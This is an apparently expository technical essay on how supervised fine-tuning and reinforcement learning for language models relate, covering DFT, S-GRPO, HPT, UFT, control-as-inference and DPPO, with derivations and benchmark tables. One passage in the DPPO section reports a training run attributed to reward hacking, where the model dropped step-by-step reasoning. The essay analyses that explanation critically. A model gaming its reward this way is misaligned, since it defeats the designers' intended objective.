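Preference likelihood is one of several ways to derive a common formula for SFT and RL. Wang and colleagues' implicit reward and Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem are two others. Other researchers start from the policy gradient, a sum of the two losses, or a probability model of success. Their formulas rest on different assumptions from Zhang and colleagues' and lead to different expectations about training.

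### SFT as a policy gradient

Suppose the policy samples outputs for a prompt and earns a reward only when it reproduces the demonstration $\tau^*$ exactly. Divide that reward by the policy's probability of the output. The policy gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[\tau=\tau^*]}{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau^*\mid x)$$

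The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\tau=\tau^*]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so only $\tau^*$ contributes to the average. The average weights $\tau^*$ by its probability, which cancels the division by that probability and leaves the SFT gradient.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use this identity to argue that SFT is RL with a badly designed reward. The reward is almost always zero, but very large for a demonstration the policy rarely produces. For a demonstration with probability 0.001 the reward is 1,000, while for one with probability 0.9 it is 1.11. They blame this weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation.

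The identity is exact if the policy gives the demonstration nonzero probability and $1/\pi_\theta$ is held constant during differentiation. The two gradients agree at each step only because the reward changes with the policy. This keeps the reward's expected value at $\pi_\theta(\tau^*)\times 1/\pi_\theta(\tau^*) = 1$ for every such policy, so there is nothing to maximise. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, therefore go too far when they conclude from the same identity that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective".

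The argument about instability also has a gap. SFT takes the demonstration straight from the dataset with a coefficient of 1, so it avoids the noise of waiting for the policy to sample it. With sampling, a reward of 1,000 that arrived once in 1,000 attempts would give very noisy estimates. If the policy can adjust each token's score freely, an SFT step raises a demonstrated token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives that token, and $1-p$ never exceeds 1.

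Still, SFT does put much more effort into unlikely tokens than it would without the division.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Reward for a match | Push on its score under SFT | Push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The preference account gives no reason to change this weighting, because it sets the probability of the preference equal to the policy's probability of the demonstration. The policy-gradient account suggests removing the division to see whether SFT then generalises more like RL.

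### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues ran that experiment with a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). It multiplies each token's loss by the policy's current probability of that token and treats the multiplier as a constant:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tau^*)\sim D}\left[\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x, a^*_{<t})\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(a^*_t\mid x, a^*_{<t})\right]$$

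Here sg ("stop gradient") marks the part treated as a constant in differentiation. Since $\pi\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, each step follows the gradient of the token's probability, whereas an SFT step follows the gradient of its logarithm. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the weight in the average over the policy's own samples changes from $1/p$ to 1, but the loss on the fixed data still carries a factor of $p$.

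*One-Token Rollout* (2025) implements the RL interpretation directly by sampling several tokens from the model at each position in a demonstration and rewarding those that match the demonstrated token. A fraction of about $p$ of the samples match, so the update approximates DFT's. A further setting penalises the tokens that do not match.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

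| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT also helped with programming, raising Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 62.2 to 67.7, while SFT lowered it to 54.9.

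These gains are large for a one-line change, but they probably don't come from making SFT more like RL. The derivation concerns whole outputs, and when Wu and colleagues weighted each demonstration by the probability of the whole output, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.75, slightly below its score before training. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 gets a weight of about $7\times10^{-10}$, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Only the token-by-token version worked well, and it treats every token as a separate one-step problem.

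Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the theory. They sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from the same Qwen model and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers averaged 23.97, DFT averaged 35.43, and GRPO with four rollouts per question averaged 32.00. SFT on a model's own correct samples already follows the policy gradient at the first step. Multiplying by $p$ moves the update away from that gradient, so DFT's 11-point gain over SFT needs another explanation.

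DFT is likely to sharpen the policy, which means making already likely answers more likely. The earlier policy gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.6 and two correct answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. SFT on its unfiltered samples leaves the scores unchanged on average. DFT on the same samples raises A's score by 0.084 on average and lowers B's and C's by 0.048 and 0.036, so it strengthens the most likely answer even though that answer is wrong. In general, the average DFT update on a policy's own unfiltered samples follows half the gradient of $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)^2$, a measure of how concentrated the policy is.

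*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a matching result for fixed data, namely that DFT eventually puts all the probability on the most common next token. If three quarters of the demonstrations give A and one quarter give B, SFT learns to give A three quarters of the time, while DFT learns to give A every time. This helps when the minority answers are mistakes or unimportant variations in wording. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Favouring the most common token does harm in the earlier case, where the right answers are split among four wordings and a single wrong answer is the most common output. If the five answers all start with different tokens, DFT converges on the wrong one.

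The weighting also makes DFT slow to learn material the model does not already partly know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues recommend SFT for teaching new facts. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in controlled synthetic tasks. DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance and could beat SFT when there were too few examples for the difficulty of the data, but it fitted highly complex data poorly.

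Because the weights come from the model in training, errors can also compound. *PriFT* (2026) reports that DFT moves further from the pretrained model than SFT does and pushes the probabilities of likely tokens closer to 1, and proposes taking the weights from a frozen pretrained model instead. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* shows that DFT starts with a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT, but that the bound loosens as the policy drifts and training becomes unstable. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) objects that reweighting changes how strongly a model imitates the demonstrated token but does not specify how to share the remaining probability among the alternatives.

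DFT's success seems to conflict with that of MaxRL, which improved RL by making the opposite change, from $p$ to $\log p$. The explanation may be that $p$ measures different things in the two methods. A low $p$ in MaxRL means that the model rarely solves the problem, so extra effort there is worthwhile, whereas a low $p$ in DFT often means only that the demonstrator chose one wording among many. The result on Natural Questions fits this explanation, since an unlikely token in a factual answer is often the fact itself.

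### A GRPO group with one member

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *S-GRPO*, derive SFT from the GRPO objective. They set the group size to one, put the demonstration in place of the rollout, set the advantage equal to the reward $r$, and drop the KL penalty. Without clipping, the quantity to maximise is the reward times the probability ratio. Near the snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a first-order expansion gives

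$$r\,\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^*\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^*\mid x)} \approx r\left[1 + \log\pi_\theta(\tau^*\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau^*\mid x)\right]$$

The 1 and the last logarithm do not depend on $\theta$. With $r = 1$, what remains is the SFT objective.

The most important assumption is the one about the advantage. A true group of one always has an advantage of zero, so it gives no training signal. Yan and colleagues can recover SFT only by removing the comparison within the group, the feature that distinguishes GRPO from earlier policy-gradient methods. They also replace a sample from the policy with a fixed demonstration. They conclude only that SFT is a special case of policy-gradient optimisation, and the expansion supports this only close to the snapshot. If the demonstration's probability has doubled since the snapshot, its coefficient is 2 in the ratio objective and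 1 in SFT.

The training method built on this derivation comes closer to unifying the two methods. The model samples five answers to a question about an image. If all five fail, the trainer replaces the least likely one with the demonstration, which gets a reward of 1. The new group's rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the demonstration has an advantage of +2 and each remaining failure has −0.5. If any answer succeeds, the trainer runs ordinary GRPO.

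In this mixed group, unlike in SFT, the demonstration beats rejected alternatives. At equal scores and with $\beta = 1$, the gradient of the log-likelihood of choosing it over the four failures has coefficients of +0.8 for the demonstration and −0.2 for each failure. S-GRPO's coefficients are 2.5 times as large, with the same signs, if we ignore length, clipping and the KL term. The preference account can connect its two cases only with this kind of sample, which S-GRPO uses only when the policy has failed.

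Yan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. The table shows results after training on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. CIDEr measures how closely the model's captions match human ones, and the other two columns show general ability.

| Training | CIDEr | MME (understanding images) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 2,333 | 0.704 |
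| SFT | 1.017 | 735 | 0.341 |
| GRPO adapted to short answers | 0.319 | 2,316 | 0.724 |
| SFT, then adapted GRPO | 0.992 | 901 | 0.412 |
| S-GRPO, demonstration in every group | 1.018 | 2,210 | 0.718 |
| S-GRPO, demonstration only after failure | 1.011 | 2,301 | 0.739 |

The model trained with S-GRPO learned the captioning style as well as the one trained with SFT, and it kept nearly all of its general ability. Most of the learning seems to come from the demonstrations, because training with the adapted GRPO without them barely improved the model. The reward also depends on the demonstrations, since a second model scores each answer's similarity to the reference caption. An answer succeeds only if its score reaches 0.9, so a good caption with different content can count as a failure. The method suits tasks with one acceptable answer better than tasks with many.

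### Expected reward plus closeness to demonstrations

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from an objective with two terms:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[r(\tau)] - \mu\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The demonstrations come from $\pi_{\text{demo}}$, and $\mu$ weights the second term. That term is forward KL, so minimising it is SFT. The gradient is the policy gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient.

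To put both parts into one expression, Lv and colleagues treat the SFT part as an extra advantage of $\mu\,\pi_{\text{demo}}/\pi_\theta$. For a prompt with a single demonstration, this is the indicator reward divided by the policy's probability again. They then write the update from each trajectory as a product of four parts:

$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{stable}}\times\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{den}}}\times\hat{A}\times\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

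The first part is a mask that switches off some updates, as clipping does. The second divides by a probability that Lv and colleagues call the reference policy, although it need not come from the frozen model that usually has that name. The third is the advantage, and the fourth is the gradient of the trajectory's probability.

| Method | Mask | Denominator | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | Current policy | 1 |
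| GRPO | Clipping | Snapshot that produced the rollouts | Reward relative to the group |
| SRFT, on its demonstrations | None | 1 | Reward relative to rollouts and demonstrations together |

SRFT is one of several earlier methods that mix demonstrations with rollouts. Wu and colleagues' DFT also fits the scheme, token by token, with both the denominator and the advantage equal to 1. The scheme is useful for comparing design choices, and Lv and colleagues discuss how each choice trades bias against noise. But almost any update can be written in this form, for the same reason that almost any update can be written as a weighted sum of log-probability gradients.

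The common objective does not make SFT and RL the same either. One can add any two objectives together, so the same construction would unify GRPO with a least-squares fit of distances. To be the same, the two methods would have to maximise the same quantity, but here each maximises its own term. The two can also conflict, although Lv and colleagues conclude that they can train together "without intrinsic conflict". For example, suppose A is the right answer, B is the wrong one, and three quarters of the demonstrations give A.

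| Objective | Best probability of A |
|---|---|
| Expected reward alone | 1 |
| Sum with $\mu = 0.1$ | 0.977 |
| Sum with $\mu = 1$ | 0.866 |
| Sum with $\mu = 10$ | 0.768 |
| SFT alone | 0.75 |

If the policy currently gives A 80% of the time, RL raises that probability and SFT lowers it. Optimizing the sum gives a compromise that depends on $\mu$. The two terms share an optimum only if the demonstrations are optimal, the same assumption that Zhang and colleagues treat as an axiom.

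#### The switching rule

Lv and colleagues' Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) chooses between the two losses for each question. The model attempts the question eight times. If the share of correct attempts is at or below a threshold, the trainer applies SFT to a demonstration. Otherwise, it applies a GRPO-style update. The threshold was 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for LLaMA. A question that the model solves 10% of the time would go to SFT 43% of the time with the Qwen threshold and 96% of the time with the LLaMA threshold.

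The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and, for the largest Qwen model, also on two tests outside mathematics. LUFFY is another method that mixes demonstrations with rollouts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same model, outside mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 29.6 | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 | 36.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
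| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 | – | – |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 60.1 | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 62.3 | 41.9 | 18.2 |

HPT had the highest average in every column. It also had the best pass@k at large $k$ (up to 1,024 attempts per question), so its higher single-attempt accuracy did not come from narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. The LLaMA comparison is less reliable than the others because its SFT, GRPO and LUFFY figures come from the LUFFY paper.

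These results are good evidence for the switching rule but weak evidence for the common objective. With a threshold of 0, the rule applies SFT exactly when all eight attempts at a question fail, so GRPO has no signal. S-GRPO uses the same trigger, and DPPO also uses SFT for such tasks. One can justify that choice without unifying the two methods. The rule also departs from the common objective, which applies both terms to every question with a fixed $\mu$. HPT instead applies one term to each question and chooses it by the policy's current success rate.

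#### Hints that shrink during training

*UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) combines the same two terms within a single solution. The trainer shows the model the first $l$ steps of a correct solution as a hint, and the model completes the solution. The objective is the reward for the completion, minus a KL penalty on the completion, plus $\beta$ times the log-probability of the hint.

The hint's length is random and averages a fraction $f$ of the solution. The method is SFT when $f = 1$, because the hint is the whole solution, and RL when $f = 0$, because there is no hint. Values in between give a mixture of the two. Training gradually lowers $f$ to zero.

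Liu and colleagues prove that hints can greatly reduce the exploration RL needs. If a solution takes $H$ steps with $B$ options at each, then for any RL algorithm without hints there is a problem on which it must explore at least $B^H/4$ complete solutions to reach a 50% success rate. With ten steps and ten options, that is 2.5 billion. With their method, the number grows only as a polynomial in $H$. This is a worst case, and a pretrained model is usually much more likely to try good solutions from the start. Their experiments also separate the effects of the reward and likelihood terms. Shrinking hints alone did worse than SFT followed by RL, but adding the log-probability of the hint brought small models up to the same level. The likelihood term therefore contributed something that the reward did not, as one would expect if the two are different objectives.

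### Control as inference

The closest rival to Zhang and colleagues' argument is *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, October 2026), which derives both DPO and a form of GRPO from models of choice. It uses control as inference, an approach that treats success as an event and searches for the policy that makes that event most probable.

Let $\mathcal{B}$ be a batch of $N$ trajectories, and let $\Phi(\mathcal{B})$ be the probability of a particular preference among them. For any policy $q$,

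$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}\sim\pi_\theta}[\Phi(\mathcal{B})] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}\sim q}[\log\Phi(\mathcal{B})] - N\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the left, so raising it raises the minimum value the left can take. The choice of $\Phi$ determines the method. For example, with a single trajectory and $\Phi$ proportional to $e^{R}$, the right-hand side is the penalised RL objective with $\beta = 1$.

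For DPO, the batch has two trajectories and $\Phi$ is the Plackett–Luce probability of their order, with the policy's log-ratio as the score. The logarithm of $\Phi$ is then DPO's objective. De Vries and colleagues divide the score by a temperature, while DPO multiplies it by $\beta$, so the temperature is $1/\beta$.

#### From a choice of winner to GRPO

For GRPO, $\Phi$ is the probability that trajectory $n$ wins, $e^{R_n}/\sum_k e^{R_k}$. This multinomial model has the same form as the probability of the first pick in a Plackett–Luce ranking, but its scores are external rewards.

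1. Nothing marks one trajectory as the winner, so de Vries and colleagues average the log-probability over all $N$ possible winners. Each trajectory contributes $\alpha_n = R_n - \log\sum_k e^{R_k}$.
2. In the exact gradient, every $\alpha_n$ multiplies the log-probability gradients of all the trajectories in the batch. They keep only the product of each $\alpha_n$ with its own trajectory's gradient.
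3. By Jensen's inequality, $\log\sum_k e^{R_k}$ is at least the mean reward, so $\alpha_n \leq R_n - \bar{R}$. They replace $\alpha_n$ with this upper bound, which is the reward minus the group mean.

For rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0, the values of $\alpha_n$ are −1.01, −1.01, −2.01 and −2.01. The upper bounds are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which are the advantages that Dr. GRPO computes. GRPO would also divide them by the standard deviation, but the derivation does not include that step.

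Maximising an upper bound does not necessarily increase the quantity it bounds, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge. If one policy has a true value of 1 and a bound of 2, and another has a true value of −5 and a bound of 3, choosing by the bound selects the worse policy. The bound in this derivation is even less informative because it applies to coefficients that multiply vectors, so it does not bound the gradient or the objective. In practice, the third step changes little when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the gap is then $\log N$, which acts as a constant baseline, plus at most 0.125.

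The second step matters more to the resulting rule. De Vries and colleagues justify it as Rao–Blackwellisation, which reduces noise without changing an average, but the products they discard do not average to zero because the sum inside $\alpha_n$ contains every trajectory's reward. Suppose a batch has two rollouts with right-or-wrong rewards and the policy succeeds with probability $p$. Without the KL term, the exact objective from the first step is $-0.693 - 0.240\,p(1-p)$. It is highest when the policy always succeeds or always fails, and at $p = 0.1$ its gradient lowers the success rate. After the second step, the update raises the success rate. The resulting rule is sensible, but it does not follow from the likelihood. Putting the group-mean advantages back into the exact gradient would give zero, because they sum to zero.

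The two cases also use the likelihood differently, since $\theta$ enters through the scores in DPO, where the data are fixed, and through the sampling in GRPO, where the scores are fixed. These two dependences correspond to the two terms of the product rule that separate SFT from RL, so the common bound includes both methods without making them equivalent.

#### Training on winners from a buffer

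De Vries and colleagues use the same framework to design an algorithm, Follow the Winners (FTW). FTW stores recent trajectories in a buffer, repeatedly draws $C$ of them at random, keeps the best $K$, and runs SFT on those. With $C = 2$, $K = 1$ and four stored trajectories, the best wins three of the six pairs, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. Better trajectories thus get more weight, but the weights depend only on the order of the rewards, not their size.

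On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, versions of FTW that kept one or two of five trajectories matched GRPO and PPO. A version that kept three collapsed after reaching a success rate of about 0.4. Rewards only marked success or failure, so when fewer than three of the five trajectories succeeded, this version also kept failures, which SFT then imitated. On question answering with a search tool, FTW scored 35.5%, compared with published scores of 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO.

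#### Noisy rewards

The framework is most useful for its predictions about noise. De Vries and colleagues find the certain reward that would give a trajectory the same weight as its uncertain reward does. They then subtract the trajectory's average reward to get its risk offset. A positive offset means that the method overvalues the uncertain reward.

For normally distributed rewards with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, compared against a buffer with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, the offset for DPO is

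$$(m - m_0)\left(\frac{s_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2 + s^2}} - 1\right)$$

The offset is $s^2/2$ under the exponential multinomial model. It is zero for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, because the advantage is linear in the reward. The table applies these formulas to an option with an average reward of 0 when the buffer has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Noise in the option's reward ($s$) | GRPO, mean-centred | DPO | Exponential multinomial |
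|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 4.5 | 1,250 |

DPO's offset cannot exceed the distance to the buffer's mean, which is 5 here. The formula pulls every option towards the mean, so DPO undervalues noisy options that are better than average, even though De Vries and colleagues call the bounded offset "boundedly risk-seeking".

They tested these predictions on a bandit, a task in which the policy repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. The best option had a mean reward of 10, and a distractor had a mean of 0 but far more variance. GRPO settled on the best option, provided the learning rate fell as the noise grew. DPO and FTW did so only when the noise was moderate, and with enough noise both drifted towards choosing at random. A fixed reward of 10 beats a distractor with a standard deviation of 10 in 84% of comparisons, but beats one with a standard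 deviation of 100 in only 54%, so with enough noise, knowing which reward was higher gives almost no information about which option is better. DPO failed at lower noise than FTW did, which the theory does not explain, since the two have the same offset when $C = 2$ and $K = 1$. In another test, where rewards were occasionally enormous, GRPO became unstable while DPO and FTW did not.

This is evidence against reading GRPO as the likelihood of a ranking. A method that used only the order of the rollouts should be as vulnerable to the distractor as DPO is. POLPO, which maximises such a likelihood, probably would be. GRPO is protected from the distractor because it uses the actual rewards, but this also makes it vulnerable to extreme values.

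However, the neutrality result does not fully cover GRPO as DeepSeekMath defines it. Suppose one option always has a reward of 1, and another has a reward of 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, so that its average is 2. In a group with one rollout of each, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1, whatever the size of the gap between the rewards. The certain option has the higher reward 90% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.8, although its average reward is lower. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.5, which has the right sign. So in groups of two, GRPO with its full normalisation uses only the order of the rewards, as DPO does. The distortion should shrink in larger groups if the standard deviation varies less from one group to the next.

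## The claimed division of labour between demonstrations and ranked attempts

Zhang and colleagues infer from the common objective that SFT adds knowledge stably because its data contain only good examples, and that RL finds and corrects flaws because its data also contain bad ones.

### What follows from the signs of the updates

This inference does not need a common objective, because it rests on two facts that each follow from one loss alone. The SFT loss contains only the log-probabilities of demonstrations. GRPO's advantages sum to zero, so a group with unequal rewards always has some negative advantages.

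SFT also lowers the probability of every output that is not a demonstration. The table uses outputs A, B and C from the earlier example, with A as the demonstration. It shows how each method pushes the outputs' scores if the policy can adjust each score freely. It groups all other outputs as one and sets $\beta = 1$.

| Output | Probability | SFT on A | Ranking likelihood, A ≻ B ≻ C | GRPO, only A correct |
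|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.50 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.71 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| All others | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

SFT pushes B down four times as hard as C because B is four times as likely, regardless of which is worse. The other two methods push down only outputs that did worse than something else in the group. So both kinds of training suppress alternatives, but only RL's suppression depends on how good they are.

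Positive examples also do not add knowledge by themselves. The first step of SFT on the model's own correct rollouts, which are all positive examples, is an ordinary policy-gradient step. DPPO's demonstrations can add something new because a teacher model wrote many of them.

Zhang and colleagues give a better argument in the introduction to the Pelican-VL report. They describe RL as a local adjustment that struggles to reach good outputs when the policy gives them almost no probability, while SFT pulls the policy towards those outputs. This argument is about which outputs the policy can sample and doesn't involve preferences or rankings.

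"Weakness detection" does not depend on GRPO's negative coefficients either. After the first RL phase, the team ran the model four times over the pool of SFT data and used rules to pick out the failures. One could do the same with a model that had never been through RL.

### DPPO's experiments

The team started from Qwen2.5-VL models. They used about 200,000 examples for SFT and 194,000 for RL to train the 7-billion-parameter version. The first loop used video clips shorter than 32 seconds, and the second allowed clips of up to 64 seconds. The third loop stopped after its RL phase, so the full sequence was RL, SFT, RL, SFT, RL.

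A stagnation score decides when each RL phase ends. For a question with success rate $p$, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$S = 1 - 4p(1-p)\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = \min\left(1,\ \frac{|p - p_{\text{previous}}|}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ lies between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the task. The phase ends when the average over a task's questions reaches 0.7. A question at 50% whose success rate is changing fast scores 0, one at 95% scores at least 0.81, and one that always fails scores 1. Since $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, the rule stops RL at roughly the point where most groups no longer contain a mix of successes and failures. It uses the absolute change in $p$, however, so a model that is quickly getting worse does not count as stagnating.

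The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved from an average of 53.0 to 63.8 over twelve benchmarks. The most relevant comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model, with the same data budget for every method. On five benchmarks of spatial and video understanding, the base model averaged 33.5, SFT alone 40.7, RL alone 39.9 and DPPO 51.0.

The 40.7 probably belongs to the RL run. That run scored 46.1 on VSI-Bench, which tests measurement and spatial reasoning in video, while the other single-method run scored 53.8 and DPPO scored 54.3. Zhang and colleagues report that DPPO scored 15.8% higher than RL on this benchmark, which fits 46.1 much better than 53.8. DPPO's lead varies by benchmark, whichever run was RL. On VSI-Bench and OmniSpatial, the better single-method run came within 1.2 points of DPPO. On the other three benchmarks, DPPO averaged 51.4, while the single-method runs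 averaged 37.4 and 34.3.

The team also tested the models when they reasoned step by step before answering.

| Training | Where2Place | VSI-Bench | COSMOS | EgoSchema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 30.3 | 51.0 | 60.6 |
| SFT only | 25.4 | 40.7 | 51.0 | 59.2 |
| RL only | 36.0 | 44.9 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
| DPPO | 59.0 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 68.8 |

Here RL beat SFT on all four benchmarks. DPPO did much better than either method on Where2Place, where the model must point to a suitable spot for an object, but no better than RL alone on COSMOS.

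These results favour using both methods, but they show little about what each contributes. The scores after each phase are more informative, and the next table gives them for direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning.

| After | Where2Place | OmniSpatial | EmbSpatialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.0 | 39.2 | 70.4 |
| RL, loop 1 | 32.2 | 40.6 | 72.4 |
| SFT, loop 1 | 38.6 | 43.8 | 72.9 |
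| RL, loop 2 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 73.2 |
| SFT, loop 2 | 49.5 | 46.3 | 74.6 |
| RL, loop 3 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 75.5 |

Every phase improved every score. On Where2Place, an RL phase added 5.7 points on average and an SFT phase added 6.3. On EmbSpatialBench, the average gains were 1.1 for RL and 1.0 for SFT. The difference was clear only on OmniSpatial, where RL added 1.0 and SFT added 2.2. If SFT supplied the knowledge and RL only refined its use, one might expect larger gains from SFT on all three. Average scores test this only roughly, though, because a correct answer counts the same whether it comes from new knowledge or from more reliable use of existing knowledge. A more direct test would measure the chance of at least one success in many attempts, before and after each phase.

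#### Training on randomly chosen data

In a further run, the team kept the data budget and the cycle but chose the data at random instead of by difficulty. After the first RL phase, this model scored 25.1 on Where2Place, while the model trained on data selected by difficulty scored 32.2. After SFT, the gap narrowed, with the randomly trained model at 35.4 and the other at 38.6. In the second RL phase, the randomly trained model began giving only final answers and lost its ability to reason step by step.

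Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. That explanation is incomplete, because their format reward checks for a reasoning trace, so an answer without one should have earned less. GRPO's group comparison could explain why the model did not recover, though not how the collapse began. Once every rollout in a group omits the reasoning, all of them miss the same part of the reward. Subtracting the group mean cancels this shared shortfall, so the model gets no signal to reason again.

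This run suggests that the choice of data matters a great deal. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that, with vision-language models, SFT on examples selected by difficulty matched or beat GRPO. Its training was also 4.9 times as efficient on ImageNet and 3.2 times as efficient on RefCOCO, a test of locating objects from descriptions. Much of DPPO's advantage over plain SFT may therefore come from data selection. Applying SFT alone to the data DPPO selected would help separate the effect of selection from that of alternation.

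Combining the two methods does not always help. *R3* (2025), a project on reward models, compared SFT on 14,000 examples with SFT on half of them followed by RL on the other half. The two performed about equally well on most benchmarks, but the combination took about 40 GPU-hours and SFT alone about 8. This does not contradict DPPO's results, because the experiment switched methods only once and did not target the model's failures. But it does show that using both kinds of training is not enough to produce those results.

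None of DPPO's runs trains on the Plackett–Luce likelihood. The RL phases use GRPO, which does not depend on the common objective. A test of the theory would replace GRPO with the ranking likelihood inside the loop and leave the data selection and SFT phases unchanged. Even good results from that test would not show that the two updates are the same.

### Training on only correct or only incorrect rollouts

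If positive examples add knowledge and negative ones correct flaws, training on one kind at a time should show the difference. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. In one version they reinforced only the correct rollouts, and in another they penalised only the incorrect ones.

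The table gives pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, and pass@256.

| Training | MATH: pass@1, pass@256 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2, 96.9 | 6.1, 46.7 | 41.0, 100.0 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1, 91.2 | 11.6, 43.3 | 62.6, 92.5 |
| Incorrect rollouts only | 75.7, 96.9 | 10.0, 53.3 | 60.9, 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3, 95.5 | 10.3, 50.0 | 61.7, 97.5 |
| Both, correct weighted by 0.1 | 76.6, 96.7 | 10.6, 56.7 | 62.0, 97.5 |

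Penalising incorrect rollouts, without any positive examples, gained most of the accuracy that GRPO gained. It also preserved pass@256, which fell on all three tests when training used only correct rollouts. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, dropped quickly when training used only correct rollouts and stayed close to the base model's when it used only incorrect ones. Entropy under GRPO and PPO was between the two.

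Zhu and colleagues explain the results through the scores of individual tokens. Reinforcing a sampled token lowers every other token's score, including those that would have led to a different correct answer. Penalising a sampled token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. The penalty is also small where the model is confident. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of only −0.01, so ordinary words and grammar in a wrong answer are largely unaffected.

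This describes a single update correctly, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer. One version of the experiment maximises $p$ and the other minimises $1-p$, so their objectives differ only by a constant. Their expected gradients are identical:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[\tau\text{ correct}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}[\tau\text{ wrong}]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

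In the earlier example with one wrong answer, A, and two correct ones, B and C, reinforcing only the correct samples changes the three scores by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06 on average. Penalising only the wrong samples gives the same average changes, because the model produces a wrong sample 60% of the time and each one changes the scores by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Giving correct samples a weight of 0.1, as in the last row of the table, also leaves the average direction unchanged.

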